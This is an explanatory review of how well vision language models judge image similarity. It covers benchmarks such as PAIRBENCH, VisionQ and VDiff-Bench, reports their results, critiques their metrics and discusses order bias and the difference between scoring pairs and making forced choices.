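After this alignment, the rocks' positions on GPT-4o's map correlated with their positions on the human map at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for red-green hue. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, reached 0.75 on hue. With ten dimensions, GPT-4o's map reached 0.80 on hue, so the ratings did contain information about hue that the smaller map had lost. Stretching and rotating a map to fit the human one raises any model's correlations, but it can't produce a match if the map lacks the relevant information. ResNet-50, an image classifier, still had a correlation of only 0.01 on hue.

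If the maps capture how people see rocks, they should also predict how people sort them. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to assign 120 of the rocks to 10 categories, and psychologists had recorded how often they put each rock in each category. Sanders and colleagues fed the maps into a standard model of categorization, in which a person compares a rock i with remembered examples j. Similarity shrinks with the distance d between the two rocks on the map:

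s(i, j) = exp(−c × d(i, j))

The probability of choosing category J depends on its share of the total similarity:

P(J | i) = (Σ of s(i, j) over examples in J)^γ / Σ over all 10 categories of the same quantity

The constant c controls how fast similarity shrinks, and γ controls how decisively people choose. A third constant, left out here, allows for random guesses. The table below gives the average correlation with the human map over its eight dimensions and how much of the variation in people's choices each map explained.

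| Source of the map | Average correlation with the human map | Variation in people's choices explained |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | does not apply | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 89.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.76 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 74.4% |
| CLIP-type encoder | 0.65 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 55.0% |

Two of the VLMs predicted people's choices better than people's own similarity ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models provide a "denoised" version of human perception. A simpler explanation is that the human map was noisy because it relied on only one or two ratings per pair. With the second prompt, GPT-4o's figure was 89.5%. When the researchers added five more properties that people had rated and let the categorization model weight each dimension separately, the GPT-4o map's lead over the human map shrank to less than one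 point (92.7% against 92.1%).

At least two things could explain the VLMs' advantage over image encoders. Sanders and colleagues propose that a VLM prompted with two images processes them jointly, while an encoder processes each image alone. Language may also help. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used text-only language models to turn captions of everyday scene photographs, most of them written by VLMs, into embeddings. These embeddings matched human similarity judgments better than features from vision-only networks did. People's sense of which scenes are alike therefore seems to depend heavily on things they could put into words. This favours VLMs on such tests, but it doesn't show how they handle differences that a caption would leave out.

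### A million judgments by named aspect

The studies of compression and rocks did not specify which aspect of the images to compare. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues released a dataset in which every question specifies an aspect, except for a set about overall similarity.

They built it from triplets of generated images. A language model wrote three variations of a prompt so that each picture would be the odd one out in some respects. In a triplet of dogs in a park, for example, one dog lies down, another sits under an overcast sky and the third has autumn trees behind it. An image generator produced the pictures, and GPT-5.2 then removed aspects that did not vary between them and added visible differences that the prompts had not mentioned. Five online workers then assigned each aspect to the picture that differed most in that respect, or answered "can't tell". For the test set, the researchers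 dropped any aspect that three or more workers could not judge. They ended up with 24,342 triplets, 257,391 combinations of a triplet and an aspect, and 1,044,495 votes.

A second, smaller set contains 4,771 forced-choice questions about the outputs of 17 real programs for editing photographs, combining them, or rebuilding scenes and objects in 3D. For each question, people saw a reference image and chose which of two outputs was closer to it in a named respect.

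The VLMs scored each pair of pictures in a triplet separately, from 0 to 10 for the named aspect, and the researchers worked out the odd one out from those scores. The fine-tuned model in the table is TPIPS (text-prompted image perceptual similarity). Wang and colleagues trained it from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding, using human votes they had collected.

| Judge | Odd-one-out | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
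| Chance | 33.3% | 50% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% | 69.5% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 8 billion parameters | 58.3% | 73.5% |
| TPIPS, 8 billion parameters | 64.7% | 79.3% |
| Human consensus | 67.5% | about 89% |

How often DreamSim agrees with people depends on the aspect of similarity in question. It gives the same answer whatever the aspect, and it agreed with people on 65.1% of the questions about overall similarity but averaged only 50.5% across all the odd-one-out questions.

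Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best general-purpose VLM on the odd-one-out questions, nine points below the human consensus. Wang and colleagues call the gap between frontier VLMs and human consensus considerable. However, their consensus formula can count the same vote twice, which inflates the result when questions have an average of only 4.7 votes each. Without the double counting, two different workers would agree on about 59% of the questions, almost exactly Gemini's score. On this set, Gemini therefore agreed with the average worker about as often as another worker would have. TPIPS scored well above that, which is possible because a model can learn the most popular answer, while individual people sometimes choose differently.

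On the forced-choice set, the shortfall remains after the same correction, which lowers the human figure to roughly 85%, still 11 points above GPT-5.4. DreamSim, which cannot take the aspect into account, also scored higher than Gemini on this set. For comparing the outputs of image-editing programs, the forced-choice result is more relevant than the odd-one-out scores because it comes from the outputs of real programs.

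Training on a fifth of the human votes produced most of the improvement. A version of TPIPS that embeds each image separately rose from 58.3% to 62.8% on the odd-one-out questions with that fifth, and reached 64.1% with all the votes. Wang and colleagues trained only the language part of the model and left the part that processes images unchanged. This suggests that the original model already picked up many of the relevant visual details and mainly lacked information about how people weigh them.

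TPIPS still mixes up aspects of similarity. When Wang and colleagues asked it to compare the number of objects in pictures against a reference showing two ducks, it scored other pictures of two ducks higher than pictures of two other objects. However, it correctly gave a low score to a picture with a different number of ducks.

The dataset has biases that could raise or lower VLMs' scores. Language models and VLMs proposed the aspects, so the dataset may leave out differences that VLMs cannot detect, which would inflate their scores. The researchers also aimed for triplets of middling difficulty, with differences too fine for current models to judge easily, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on a random sample of photographs. All the odd-one-out pictures came from one image generator and from prompts that favour attractive images.

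### Why the two sets of results differ

The studies of compression and of named aspects seem to reach opposite conclusions, partly because their chance levels differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash covered 81% of the distance from chance to the published human figure on Zhang and colleagues' patches, and Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 73% on the odd-one-out questions. These results are closer together than the raw scores of 69.4% and 58.4%, even though the second test is harder and used a newer model.

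The prompts were also very different. Sargent and colleagues asked for detailed reasoning and pooled several runs. Wang and colleagues asked for a bare number at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable next token, and averaged only over the two orders of the images. Wang and colleagues' scores may therefore underestimate how well the same models could do with a more thorough procedure. Neither group tried the other's procedure on its own questions, so the size of the effect is unknown from these studies.

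Pooling runs would probably help, as it did for Sargent and colleagues. The case for reasoning is weaker, since it did not bring scores closer to people's in Chen and colleagues' tests or in Peng and colleagues' test of subject preservation. Those tests used older models, and newer ones reason better, but a builder should still test reasoning before adopting it. The form of the question also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with people rose to 62.0% when Wang and colleagues showed it all three pictures and asked directly for the odd one out.

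### Choosing the best output on a named criterion

*VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) tested vision language models, including some that reason before answering. Its 309 questions come from computer vision papers, which often print the outputs of several methods side by side and state which is best on some criterion, such as sharp edges or a complete surface. Each question shows two to four images, without the names of the methods, and asks which is best on one criterion. The correct answer is the output judged best in the original paper. Most of the questions concern quality rather than similarity, but one group asks how faithfully an output matches a source or target image.

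Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's judgments best of 21 VLMs, scoring 68.6%, compared with 32.2% for chance. GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58%. The best conventional measure of image quality, which scores each image on its own, reached 41.7%.

Authors have an interest in preferring their own method, so Vu and colleagues had two people with a background in computer vision answer 126 of the questions without seeing the authors' choices. When the raters gave an answer, they agreed with the paper's authors 58.4% and 68.2% of the time, although the second rater answered "cannot tell" on 30% of the questions. Gemini agreed with the authors on 71.4% of the same 126 questions. On 15 questions, both raters chose the same output and the authors chose a different one, so disagreeing with the authors is not always a mistake. But on the 47 questions where both raters agreed with the authors,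 Gemini still chose something else about one time in five.

Vu and colleagues then checked what the answers depended on, using six of the models. With blank images, accuracy fell to about chance, so the models did not guess the answers from the wording. Mirroring the images left the scores of the three models tested almost unchanged, which makes it unlikely that those models had memorized the published figures. But when the researchers replaced the criterion with "Which output is better overall?", the six models kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy; Gemini, for example, fell from 70.9% to 63.8%.

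This result is worrying for anyone who wants a judge to compare only pose or only colour, because it suggests that the models largely choose the output that looks best in general. But the design of the test weakens this evidence. The correct answer is always the paper's own method or a variant of it, and authors have little reason to print an example in which their method looks worse overall. If the same output is best both on the named criterion and in general, a judge can ignore the criterion and still be right. The human raters always saw the criterion, but they too might have kept most of their accuracy without it.

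The reference image made more difference than the criterion. The standard questions omitted the reference image, even when they were about fidelity to it. On the 205 questions where the researchers could add it, along with the question's full wording, Gemini's accuracy rose by 4.9 points to 74.6%, and three other models gained 8 to 10 points. The smallest model lost 9 points, perhaps because it had trouble with the extra images.

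A test can only show whether a judge follows the criterion if it has questions where two criteria favour different outputs, and Vu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs has none. Wang and colleagues came closer by trying to build triplets in which the odd one out changes with the aspect. On those triplets, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat DreamSim, which ignores the aspect, by 8 points. TPIPS beat it by 14, so Gemini seems to use the named aspect somewhat, but less than it could.

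## What tests with controlled image pairs show

People often disagree when they rate how similar two images are. Two photographs also usually differ in several ways at once, so when a model judges a pair wrongly, researchers can't tell which difference it missed. They can avoid both problems by making the pairs themselves. If a program blurs a photograph, the blur is the only difference between the original and the copy, and no rater has to confirm it.

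Feizi, Rajeswar and colleagues released *PAIRBENCH*, a test of this kind for VLM judges, in February 2025 and revised it under a new title in May. The design and figures here come from the February version, and the revision may differ. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The design is still worth studying because anyone who builds a similar test can easily repeat its mistakes.

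### Building the pairs

Feizi and colleagues took 500 photographs from COCO, the collection of everyday scenes, and 500 from a subset of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They applied five changes to each: colour jitter (random changes to brightness, contrast and the like), rotation, Gaussian blur, a shift in perspective, and an elastic transformation, which warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber. For each change, every original appears in three pairs:

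- with a copy of itself shrunk to 95% of its size
- with a copy that has undergone the change
- with a changed copy of some other photograph, picked at random

The prompt tells the judge either to notice the change or to ignore it. For blur, the first version says the score should fall if one image is a blurred copy of the other, and the second says it should stay high. The judge gives a score from 1 to 10 and then a reason, so writing the reason can't improve the score. The researchers wrote five wordings of the prompt, drew one at random for each pair, and presented every pair in both orders.

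| Pair | Expected score when told to notice | Expected score when told to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical copy | 10 | 10 |
| Changed copy | 8 | 10 |
| Unrelated photograph | 1 | 1 |

Testing a judge with both instructions, one to count a rotation as a difference and one to ignore it, shows whether the judge can detect the rotation and whether it can ignore it on request. A judge that succeeds under only one instruction lacks one of these abilities.

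A harder group of tests uses 826 photographs, each showing two objects. The changed picture shows the objects in a different arrangement, sometimes combined with one of the five other changes. Two more tests pair these photographs with captions instead of images. There are 24 tests in all, each run under both instructions.

### The main measure

Feizi and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the expected ones using normalized mutual information, which measures how well one set of scores predicts the other. They decided against measuring how far apart the scores were because the prompt contains no scored examples, so a judge has no basis for giving a blurred copy the expected 8 rather than a 7.

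The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of how varied a set of values is. If a value x turns up with probability p(x), then

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is 0 when every value is the same, and log₂ 3, or 1.585, when three values are equally common. With S for the judge's scores and T for the expected ones, the measure is

NMI(S, T) = 2 × (H(S) + H(T) − H(S, T)) / (H(S) + H(T))

where H(S, T) is the entropy of the combinations of the two. The result is 0 if the judge's scores have no relation to the expected ones, and 1 if each score can be worked out from the other. This version divides by the average of the two entropies. There are other common versions, and the February text does not specify which one the researchers used.

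Suppose a judge cannot see blur at all. It gives 10 to near-identical copies, 10 to blurred copies and 1 to unrelated photographs, and it does so every time. When the prompt tells it to ignore blur, these are exactly the expected scores, so it gets a perfect 1. When the prompt tells it to notice blur, the expected scores are 10, 8 and 1, and the calculation goes as follows:

- H(T) = 1.585, because the three expected scores are equally common.
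- H(S) = 0.918, because two-thirds of the judge's scores are 10 and one-third are 1.
- H(S, T) = 1.585, because there are three equally common combinations.
- NMI = 2 × 0.918 / (0.918 + 1.585) = 0.73

Averaged over the two instructions, a judge that cannot see the difference under test scores 87%.

A judge that always takes a point off for blur, even when told to ignore it, has the opposite fault and does equally well. It answers 10, 9 and 1, which gets it 1 for noticing blur and 0.73 for ignoring it.

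Mutual information also treats scores as labels and ignores their size. A judge that used the scale backwards, giving 1 to near-identical copies, 3 to blurred ones and 10 to unrelated photographs, would get a perfect NMI of 1 when told to notice blur. A search engine using it would return the worst matches first. A second judge might give near-identical copies 10 or 9, blurred copies 8 or 7, and unrelated photographs 2 or 1, using each of the two scores half the time. It would always rank the three kinds of pair correctly, and none of its scores would be more than a point off, but its NMI would be only 0.76. A rank correlation, which checks whether higher scores go with higher expected scores, would rate the second judge above the first.

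### Symmetry, spread and control

The second measure is symmetry within a tolerance of one point. It is the share of pairs (a, b) for which

|s(a, b) − s(b, a)| ≤ 1

where s(a, b) is the score when a comes first. A reply that breaks the required format or falls outside the scale counts as a failure.

Feizi and colleagues give an example in which both images show the same sandwich, but one has a strong purple tint, and the model was told to ignore colour changes. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the pair 10 in one order and 1 when the images were swapped, misidentifying the tinted sandwich as a mould, "possibly for dental work". GPT-4o scored a pair of sandwich images 8 in one order and 3 in the other. The researchers chose these cases as examples of errors, so the cases show how large the differences can get but not how common they are.

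Symmetry alone is weak evidence that a judge is good, since a judge that gave every pair a 5 would be perfectly symmetric. The tolerance also hides differences that matter in a close ranking, where one point can decide which result comes first. Averaging the scores from both orders makes any judge symmetric, but the average can still be wrong.

The third measure, which Feizi and colleagues call smoothness, is the entropy of the valid scores. They meant it to separate a judge that makes fine distinctions from one that treats every pair as either the same or completely different. But entropy is highest when all ten scores are equally common, so a judge that picked scores at random would reach the maximum. A judge that gave exactly the expected scores would reach only 48% of the maximum when told to notice the change, and 28% when told to ignore it.

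A new prompt can also change the spread of scores without making the judge more discerning, as it did for GPT-4o in the rock study by Sanders and colleagues. Feizi and colleagues conclude that smoothness is a trait that may or may not suit a given use, and is not strictly a sign of quality.

The fourth measure, controllability, compares the main measure under the two instructions. If N is the result when the judge should notice the change, and G the result when it should ignore it, then

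controllability = 1 − |N − G| / √(N × G)

(The February text prints only the fraction, for which lower is better, but its table of results uses one minus the fraction.)

This formula rewards a judge for doing equally well under both instructions, even if it does badly under both. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, scored 9.9% on the main measure when told to notice colour jitter in the COCO photographs and 9.6% when told to ignore it. Its scores were almost unrelated to the expected ones, yet its controllability is 96%. The judge that always answers 10, 10 and 1 still gets 69%, although its answers never change with the instruction. A more direct measure would be how much the score of the same changed copy rises when the prompt switches from "notice" to "ignore", which would be zero for that judge.

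### What the 2024 models scored

Feizi and colleagues tested 23 models, counting different sizes and versions separately. They left out some larger models, including Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-90B, which they could reach only through an online service called OpenRouter. These models did far worse on OpenRouter than much smaller ones, and the researchers suspected a fault in the service. The table shows average results across all 24 tests for five of the ten models in their main comparison.

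| Model | Main measure | Symmetry | Entropy | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.6% | 93.2% | 1.34 | 74.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 55.1% | 95.2% | 1.42 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 54.0% | 91.5% | 1.54 | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.6% | 88.7% | 1.17 | 88.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 35.8% | 74.9% | 1.67 | 75.2% |

Of the ten models, a different one leads on each of the four measures. Feizi and colleagues therefore warn against using one default judge for every task. But given how the measures work, leading on one does not necessarily mean a model judges better. Pixtral leads on entropy but has the second-lowest symmetry, so its varied scores may reflect inconsistency more than fine judgment.

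The symmetry figures also need a small correction. InternVL2.5-8B and several other open models accept an image only at the start of the prompt, so both orders produced the same prompt on the two caption tests, and these models automatically received perfect symmetry scores.

Scores also vary widely between kinds of pair. On the altered COCO and ImageNet photographs, Gemini 1.5 Pro comes first with 72.8%, and GPT-4o falls to 61.5%. On the rearranged objects, GPT-4o leads Gemini by 52.2% to 39.9%. All the models do badly on the caption tests, where the top four in the table score 25% to 28%. The choice of model therefore depends on whether the task is to find altered copies of photographs or to compare the positions of objects.

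Scores also differed between versions of the same model. On the altered photographs, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 59.3%, the August version 50.8% and the November version 61.5%. The smaller, cheaper GPT-4o mini averaged 56.8%, which was higher than the August version of GPT-4o. A test result for "GPT-4o" is therefore of little use without the version date.

### Why a blind judge would have won

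The next table compares four models' averages on the altered photographs with a baseline from the worked example. The baseline is the score of a judge that cannot see any of the five changes and always answers 10, 10 and 1.

| Judge | Told to notice | Told to ignore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to the change (calculated) | 73% | 100% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.8% | 69.9% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.0% | 70.5% | 70.2% |
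| InternVL2.5-8B | 65.1% | 70.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 57.9% | 65.2% | 61.5% |

The blind judge beats every real model on average, and would still do so if Feizi and colleagues had used another common version of the measure. With the strictest version, which divides by the larger of the two entropies, the blind judge scores 58% for noticing and 79% on average. Under the "ignore" instruction, no model scored above 82% on any of the ten photograph tests.

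The models appear to have noticed at least some of the changes to the images. In the printed sandwich examples, Gemini's written reason mentions a strong purple filter, and GPT-4o's mentions substantial colour jittering. The blind judge wins because its scores never vary, and the main measure penalises a judge for giving different scores to pairs of the same kind. Some of that variation is a real fault, such as when a score depends on the order of the images, but some may reflect good judgment.

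The expected score is 8 for every changed copy, but a sensible judge would take more off for a strong purple tint than for a slight change in brightness. If the strength varies from pair to pair, the judge's scores should vary too, and the test counts this as error. For all four models in the table, colour jitter gave the lowest result of the five changes under the "notice" instruction. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, scored 53% on it in the COCO photographs, against 90% for blur. The models may tend to disregard colour, or they may have graded the tints by strength, and the measure can't distinguish the two.

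Unrelated photographs raise the same difficulty, because two pictures drawn at random sometimes have a lot in common. One printed example pairs a photograph of people sitting on rocks near birds with one of a person reaching out to a bird in the mountains. Pixtral scored this pair 8 with the images in one order and 2 with them reversed. The 8 is too high, but many people would probably give such a pair more than the expected score of 1.

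The prompts also add some variation. One of the five wordings specifies a "moderate" score when images are identical but fail the condition, while the other four require only that such a pair score higher than unrelated images. A judge that followed each wording exactly might give a blurred copy 5 under the first and 8 under the rest. This difference would lower its result on the main measure by about seven points, even if it were perfect in every other way.

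These problems all arise because the designers chose the expected scores. The paper's abstract describes the main measure as alignment with human annotations, but the test compares the judge with scores fixed in advance, partly to avoid the cost of human ratings. Choosing 8 does no harm in itself, since mutual information would be the same with a 5. But it is questionable to assume that all changed copies deserve one score and all unrelated pairs another. A few human ratings for each kind of pair would show how much people's scores vary, and therefore how much variation a judge should be allowed.

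Feizi and colleagues also argue that their main measure predicts how models do on other benchmarks. Across the 23 models, its rank correlation was 0.89 with MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, and 0.50 with OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. They suggest using it as a lightweight substitute for such benchmarks while training a model. However, several of the 23 models scored close to zero on nearly everything, and almost any visual task would separate those from GPT-4o. The correlations for symmetry, which are more useful to someone choosing a judge, range from 0.10 to 0.43, so a high place on a general leaderboard is a poor guide to whether a model's scores depend on the order of the images.

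### Image encoders on the same pairs

Feizi and colleagues also ran the altered photographs through plain image encoders: DINOv2 in three sizes, and CLIP models trained by OpenAI and by LAION, a group that publishes open training data. They computed the cosine similarity of each pair, rescaled it to a range of 1 to 10 and rounded it to a whole number.

An encoder can't follow an instruction to ignore rotation, so the researchers instead rotated each image by five random amounts, averaged the five embeddings, and compared the averages. Each average covers five orientations, so the image's original orientation should matter less. For the "notice" instruction, they used the ordinary embeddings.

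The encoders usually beat the open VLMs and roughly matched the closed ones, except on colour jitter. They are far smaller and cheaper to run, and by design their scores don't depend on the order of the two images.

The comparison favours the encoders in two ways. First, under the "ignore" instruction, the encoders were paired with a program that applies the exact change in question, while the VLMs received only a description in words. This method works for blur or rotation, but no simple program can turn a photographed car to face the other way, so the method could not make an encoder disregard the car's direction. Feizi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is why they left the encoders out of the tests with rearranged objects. Second, an encoder always gives a pair the same number, and rounding removes small variations between pairs. The main measure rewards this consistency.

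Even so, half of the comparison used ordinary embeddings, and the result sets a sensible minimum for a VLM judge. If the task is to recognize a blurred or warped photograph, a VLM has to beat the cosine similarity between embeddings, which takes very little compute. The VLMs contain image encoders, so at least some of their errors probably arise between encoding the images and writing a score.

### Tests of newer models

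*VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026), published in September, is the closest test of 2026 models, but it addresses only some of the same questions. A model is given two images, always in the same order, and picks the true difference from four statements, one of which is that there is no difference. The model gives no similarity score and is never told to ignore a change, so the test provides no new figures for symmetry or controllability. Every pair contains a real difference, so the test can't measure how often a model reports changes between identical images.

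Its advantage is that it tests directly whether a model can see a change. Of the 1,756 questions, 447 use photographs of faces that the researchers altered with software, in ways that resemble Feizi and colleagues' colour jitter and blur. In one set, they added random noise to every pixel. In another, they smoothed skin and fine detail but preserved edges. In the third, they shifted the colour of the whole image by at most 12 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the share of correct answers. The texture column also includes 27 questions about other surface details.

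| Model | Noise | Texture, mainly smoothing | Whole-image colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 83.1% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.3% | 26.6% | 57.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 5.3% | 15.3% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 45.3% | 8.5% | 21.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.3% | 3.4% | 6.1% |

Random guessing would get 25%. Several models fall far below that because they choose "no difference", which is always wrong. Wan and colleagues also found that capitalization and punctuation alone were enough to answer 61% of the questions about objects that appear or disappear, which makes those results hard to interpret. On the three sets in the table, accuracy from the same cues was 33% or less, about what someone would get by ruling out "no difference" and guessing.

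The best models of 2026 can therefore detect subtle changes to a whole image most of the time, and the results don't divide by whether a model is open or closed. Kimi K2.5, an open model, did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, while xAI's Grok 4.3 missed nearly all the noise. Newer versions didn't always do better. Kimi K3 scored 84.2% over the whole test, below K2.5's 89.2%.

InternVL3.5-8B is a later version of the open model that came second in the table of 2024 results. The earlier model scored 78% when Feizi and colleagues told it to notice blur in the COCO photographs, while the newer one recognized only 3% of the texture changes. The model has not necessarily got worse, because the two tests differ in their images, their questions and probably the strength of the changes. The 78% score is also not strong evidence that this family of models could see blur, because a judge that cannot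 see blur would score only a few points lower on that test.

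## Scores, forced choices and the order of the images

The best VLMs of 2026 can usually detect a subtle change between two pictures, but the reliability of their judgments also depends on the prompt. It matters especially whether the prompt asks for scores or a choice, and which image comes first.

### One choice or two scores

A judge can decide which of two edited photographs is closer to the original in two ways. It can look at all three pictures in one request and name the closer one, or it can score each edited photograph against the original in separate requests, and a program then picks the photograph with the higher score.

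Wang and colleagues tried both methods on their forced-choice questions about the outputs of real programs. For the direct choice, they joined the three pictures side by side, with the reference in the middle, and asked whether the left or right candidate was more similar to the reference in the named aspect. For the pair scores from 0 to 10, they joined two pictures at a time. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

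| Judge | All questions, direct choice | All questions, pair scores | 3D scenes, direct choice | 3D scenes, pair scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9% | 73.7% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.1% | 70.7% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9% | 59.2% | 95.1% | 47.3% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.5% | 57.0% | 86.5% | 23.6% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 51.3% | 65.8% | 54.5% | 88.7% |
| LPIPS | does not apply | 69.5% | does not apply | 96.9% |

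GPT-5.4 did about four points worse when it had to score pairs instead of choosing directly, and Gemini did more than five points worse. DreamSim, an older measure, got 72.9% on these questions, which is better than Gemini's result from scoring pairs but three points worse than its result from choosing directly. Some of the apparent weakness of VLMs on this test therefore came from the form of the question.

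The 3D scenes show the largest drop. Three programs rebuilt six scenes from photographs and rendered them from a new viewpoint, and the reference was a real photograph from the same viewpoint. InternVL3.5-14B, an open model, fell from 86.5% to 23.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so its scores usually ranked the worse rendering higher. LPIPS did very well, probably because it compares features position by position and the renderings line up almost exactly with the photograph.

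Wang and colleagues do not explain this result. Ties are unlikely to have pushed it below 50%, since breaking them at random would pull it towards 50%. The judge may have consistently given the wrong program higher scores. Each pairing of two programs supplied a third of the triplets. If people always ranked the three programs in the same order, a judge that moved their least favourite to the top would get two of the three pairings wrong and score about 33%. A judge that reversed the whole order would score close to 0%.

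The drop does not always occur. GPT-5.4 lost nothing on the 3D scenes, and InternVL3.5-1B did much better with pair scores than with direct choices, where it was barely above chance. Three pictures at once may be too much for such a small model. Trying both forms on their own images would help anyone building a judge choose between them.

Zhang (2026) reports in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* that scoring the options one at a time usually lowered the accuracy of VLMs that pick from a list, although it had not done so for text models.

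Training can remove most of the difference. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one model to pick the odd one out of three pictures directly, and it agreed with people 65.0% of the time. TPIPS, which scores pairs, reached 64.7% on the same questions.

### Ties and bunched scores

A judge that chooses between two candidates directly only has to see which is closer. If it instead scores each one in a separate request and a program compares the scores, it has to apply the same standard both times, and the scale has to be fine enough to show the difference. For example, if two edited photographs deserve an 8.8 and a 9.3, a judge that answers in whole numbers gives both a 9.

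Ties become more common when scores bunch together. If all 11 scores from 0 to 10 were equally common, two independent scores would match 9% of the time. Suppose instead that a judge gives an 8 to 30% of pairs, a 9 to 40% and a 10 to 30%. Two scores then match in

0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 34%

of cases. If the judge is right about 90% of the pairs that it does separate, and a coin decides the ties, its accuracy is 0.66 × 90% + 0.34 × 50%, or about 76%. In practice, two candidates for the same reference often resemble each other, so ties may be even more frequent.

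Averaging the scores from both image orders adds half points to the scale. Averaging all possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each, makes exact ties rare, but this was not possible with GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so ties may account for part of what those two models lost. A scale of 0 to 100 helps only if the judge uses the extra numbers.

The scale from −5 to 5 that Sargent and colleagues used is a compromise between scores and forced choices. Negative ratings favour the first compressed version and positive ratings favour the second, so the judge compares the candidates directly and also indicates how strong the preference is.

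### What a choice leaves out

A judge that must pick A or B will pick one even if both are equally close to the reference or neither resembles it. A shop that wants to recommend similar products only when it has a good match needs scores with a cut-off, such as 7 out of 10, and forced choices alone don't provide scores.

Choices also need far more requests than scores when the list is long. Ranking 100 candidates takes 100 scores, but 4,950 choices if the judge compares every pair. A sorting algorithm can reduce this to fewer than 600, but only works reliably if the choices are consistent. If the judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no order agrees with all three choices.

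A single choice does not show how much closer one image is, but a large set of choices does contain this information, and training can extract it. Wang and colleagues trained TPIPS to produce pair scores even though their annotators had only ever picked the odd one out. They assumed that the more similar two images are, the more likely people are to pick the third. If s₁₂ is the model's similarity score for images 1 and 2, then

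P(image 3 is the odd one out) = exp(s₁₂/τ) / (exp(s₁₂/τ) + exp(s₁₃/τ) + exp(s₂₃/τ))

The constant τ, set to 0.05, controls how strongly a difference in scores affects the probabilities. If the scores are 0.80 for images 1 and 2, 0.70 for 1 and 3, and 0.65 for 2 and 3, the model predicts that 84% of people will pick image 3, 11% image 2 and 4% image 1. Training adjusts the scores to bring these percentages closer to the real votes, which moves the scores apart when the vote is unanimous and closer together when it is evenly split.

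### When the order decides the answer

In one comparison, Sargent and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash an original picture followed by two nearly identical reconstructions. It chose the second, citing better whiskers and a more accurate nose colour. When the researchers swapped the reconstructions, it again chose the second, which it had previously rejected, citing less smudged flowers.

In *When the Judge Acts* (October 2026), Seo measured how common such reversals are. The judge had to choose among several images, as in a forced choice, but it picked the one that best matched a written request, such as one for a Chilean family lunch, rather than a reference image. Seo used 300 requests, each with three or four generated images that people had already rated, and showed the judge every set in three orders.

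With 100 sets of three images and 200 sets of four, a judge with no preference for any position would pick the first image in

(100 × 1/3 + 200 × 1/4) / 300 = 27.8%

of cases. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, picked it 48.8% of the time, and its choice changed with the order on 59.7% of the requests. In that run it also had to rank all the images, which could have drawn it to the first label. When Seo asked for the choice alone, the model still picked the first image 44.8% of the time and changed its choice on 54% of the requests. Replacing the labels A to D with arbitrary codes did not help either.

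For the Chilean lunch, the model picked whichever image came first in all three orders. People had rated those three images 0, 0.5 and 0.83 out of 1. Across all the requests, the model's choices in the original order had an average rating of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for random choice and 0.93 for the best image in each set. Choosing the image whose CLIP embedding had the highest cosine similarity to that of the request, a method that does not depend on the order, gave an average of 0.80.

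The model changed its choice on 63% of the requests where people's ratings of the images were closest together, and still did so on 54% of those where the ratings were furthest apart.

A judge can also be inconsistent without favouring any position, so counting how often each position wins can miss the problem. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B picked the first image 27.3% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance, but its choice changed with the order of the images on 43% of the requests.

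Vu and colleagues found both patterns when they re-ordered the options in their test of computer vision outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the same output in every order on 64.7% of the questions, and Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, did so on 20.4%. Random answers would match in every order on 13.8%. Gemini picked the last option 36.3% of the time, when about 30% would be expected, while Gemma showed no preference for it. Averaging over all the orders changed the accuracy of the six judges by less than four points, so a stable accuracy score is weak evidence that the individual answers are stable.

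Inconsistency varies widely between tests. Zhang tested seven VLMs and found that reversing the list of options changed between 3.5% and 36% of answers on most datasets, and between 30% and 45% on MMMU's college-level questions. Feizi and colleagues measured symmetry in models from 2024 and found that the scores for pairs of images also depended on the order of the images.

### Why the order matters to a model

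The order of the images probably matters because, in the usual design of a language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If image A comes first, the model processes A without any information about B, but it can use A when it processes B. Swapping the images reverses this, which changes the calculation. The model also receives each token's position, and the last image is closest to where the answer begins. In the training data, some positions may also have held the right answer more often.

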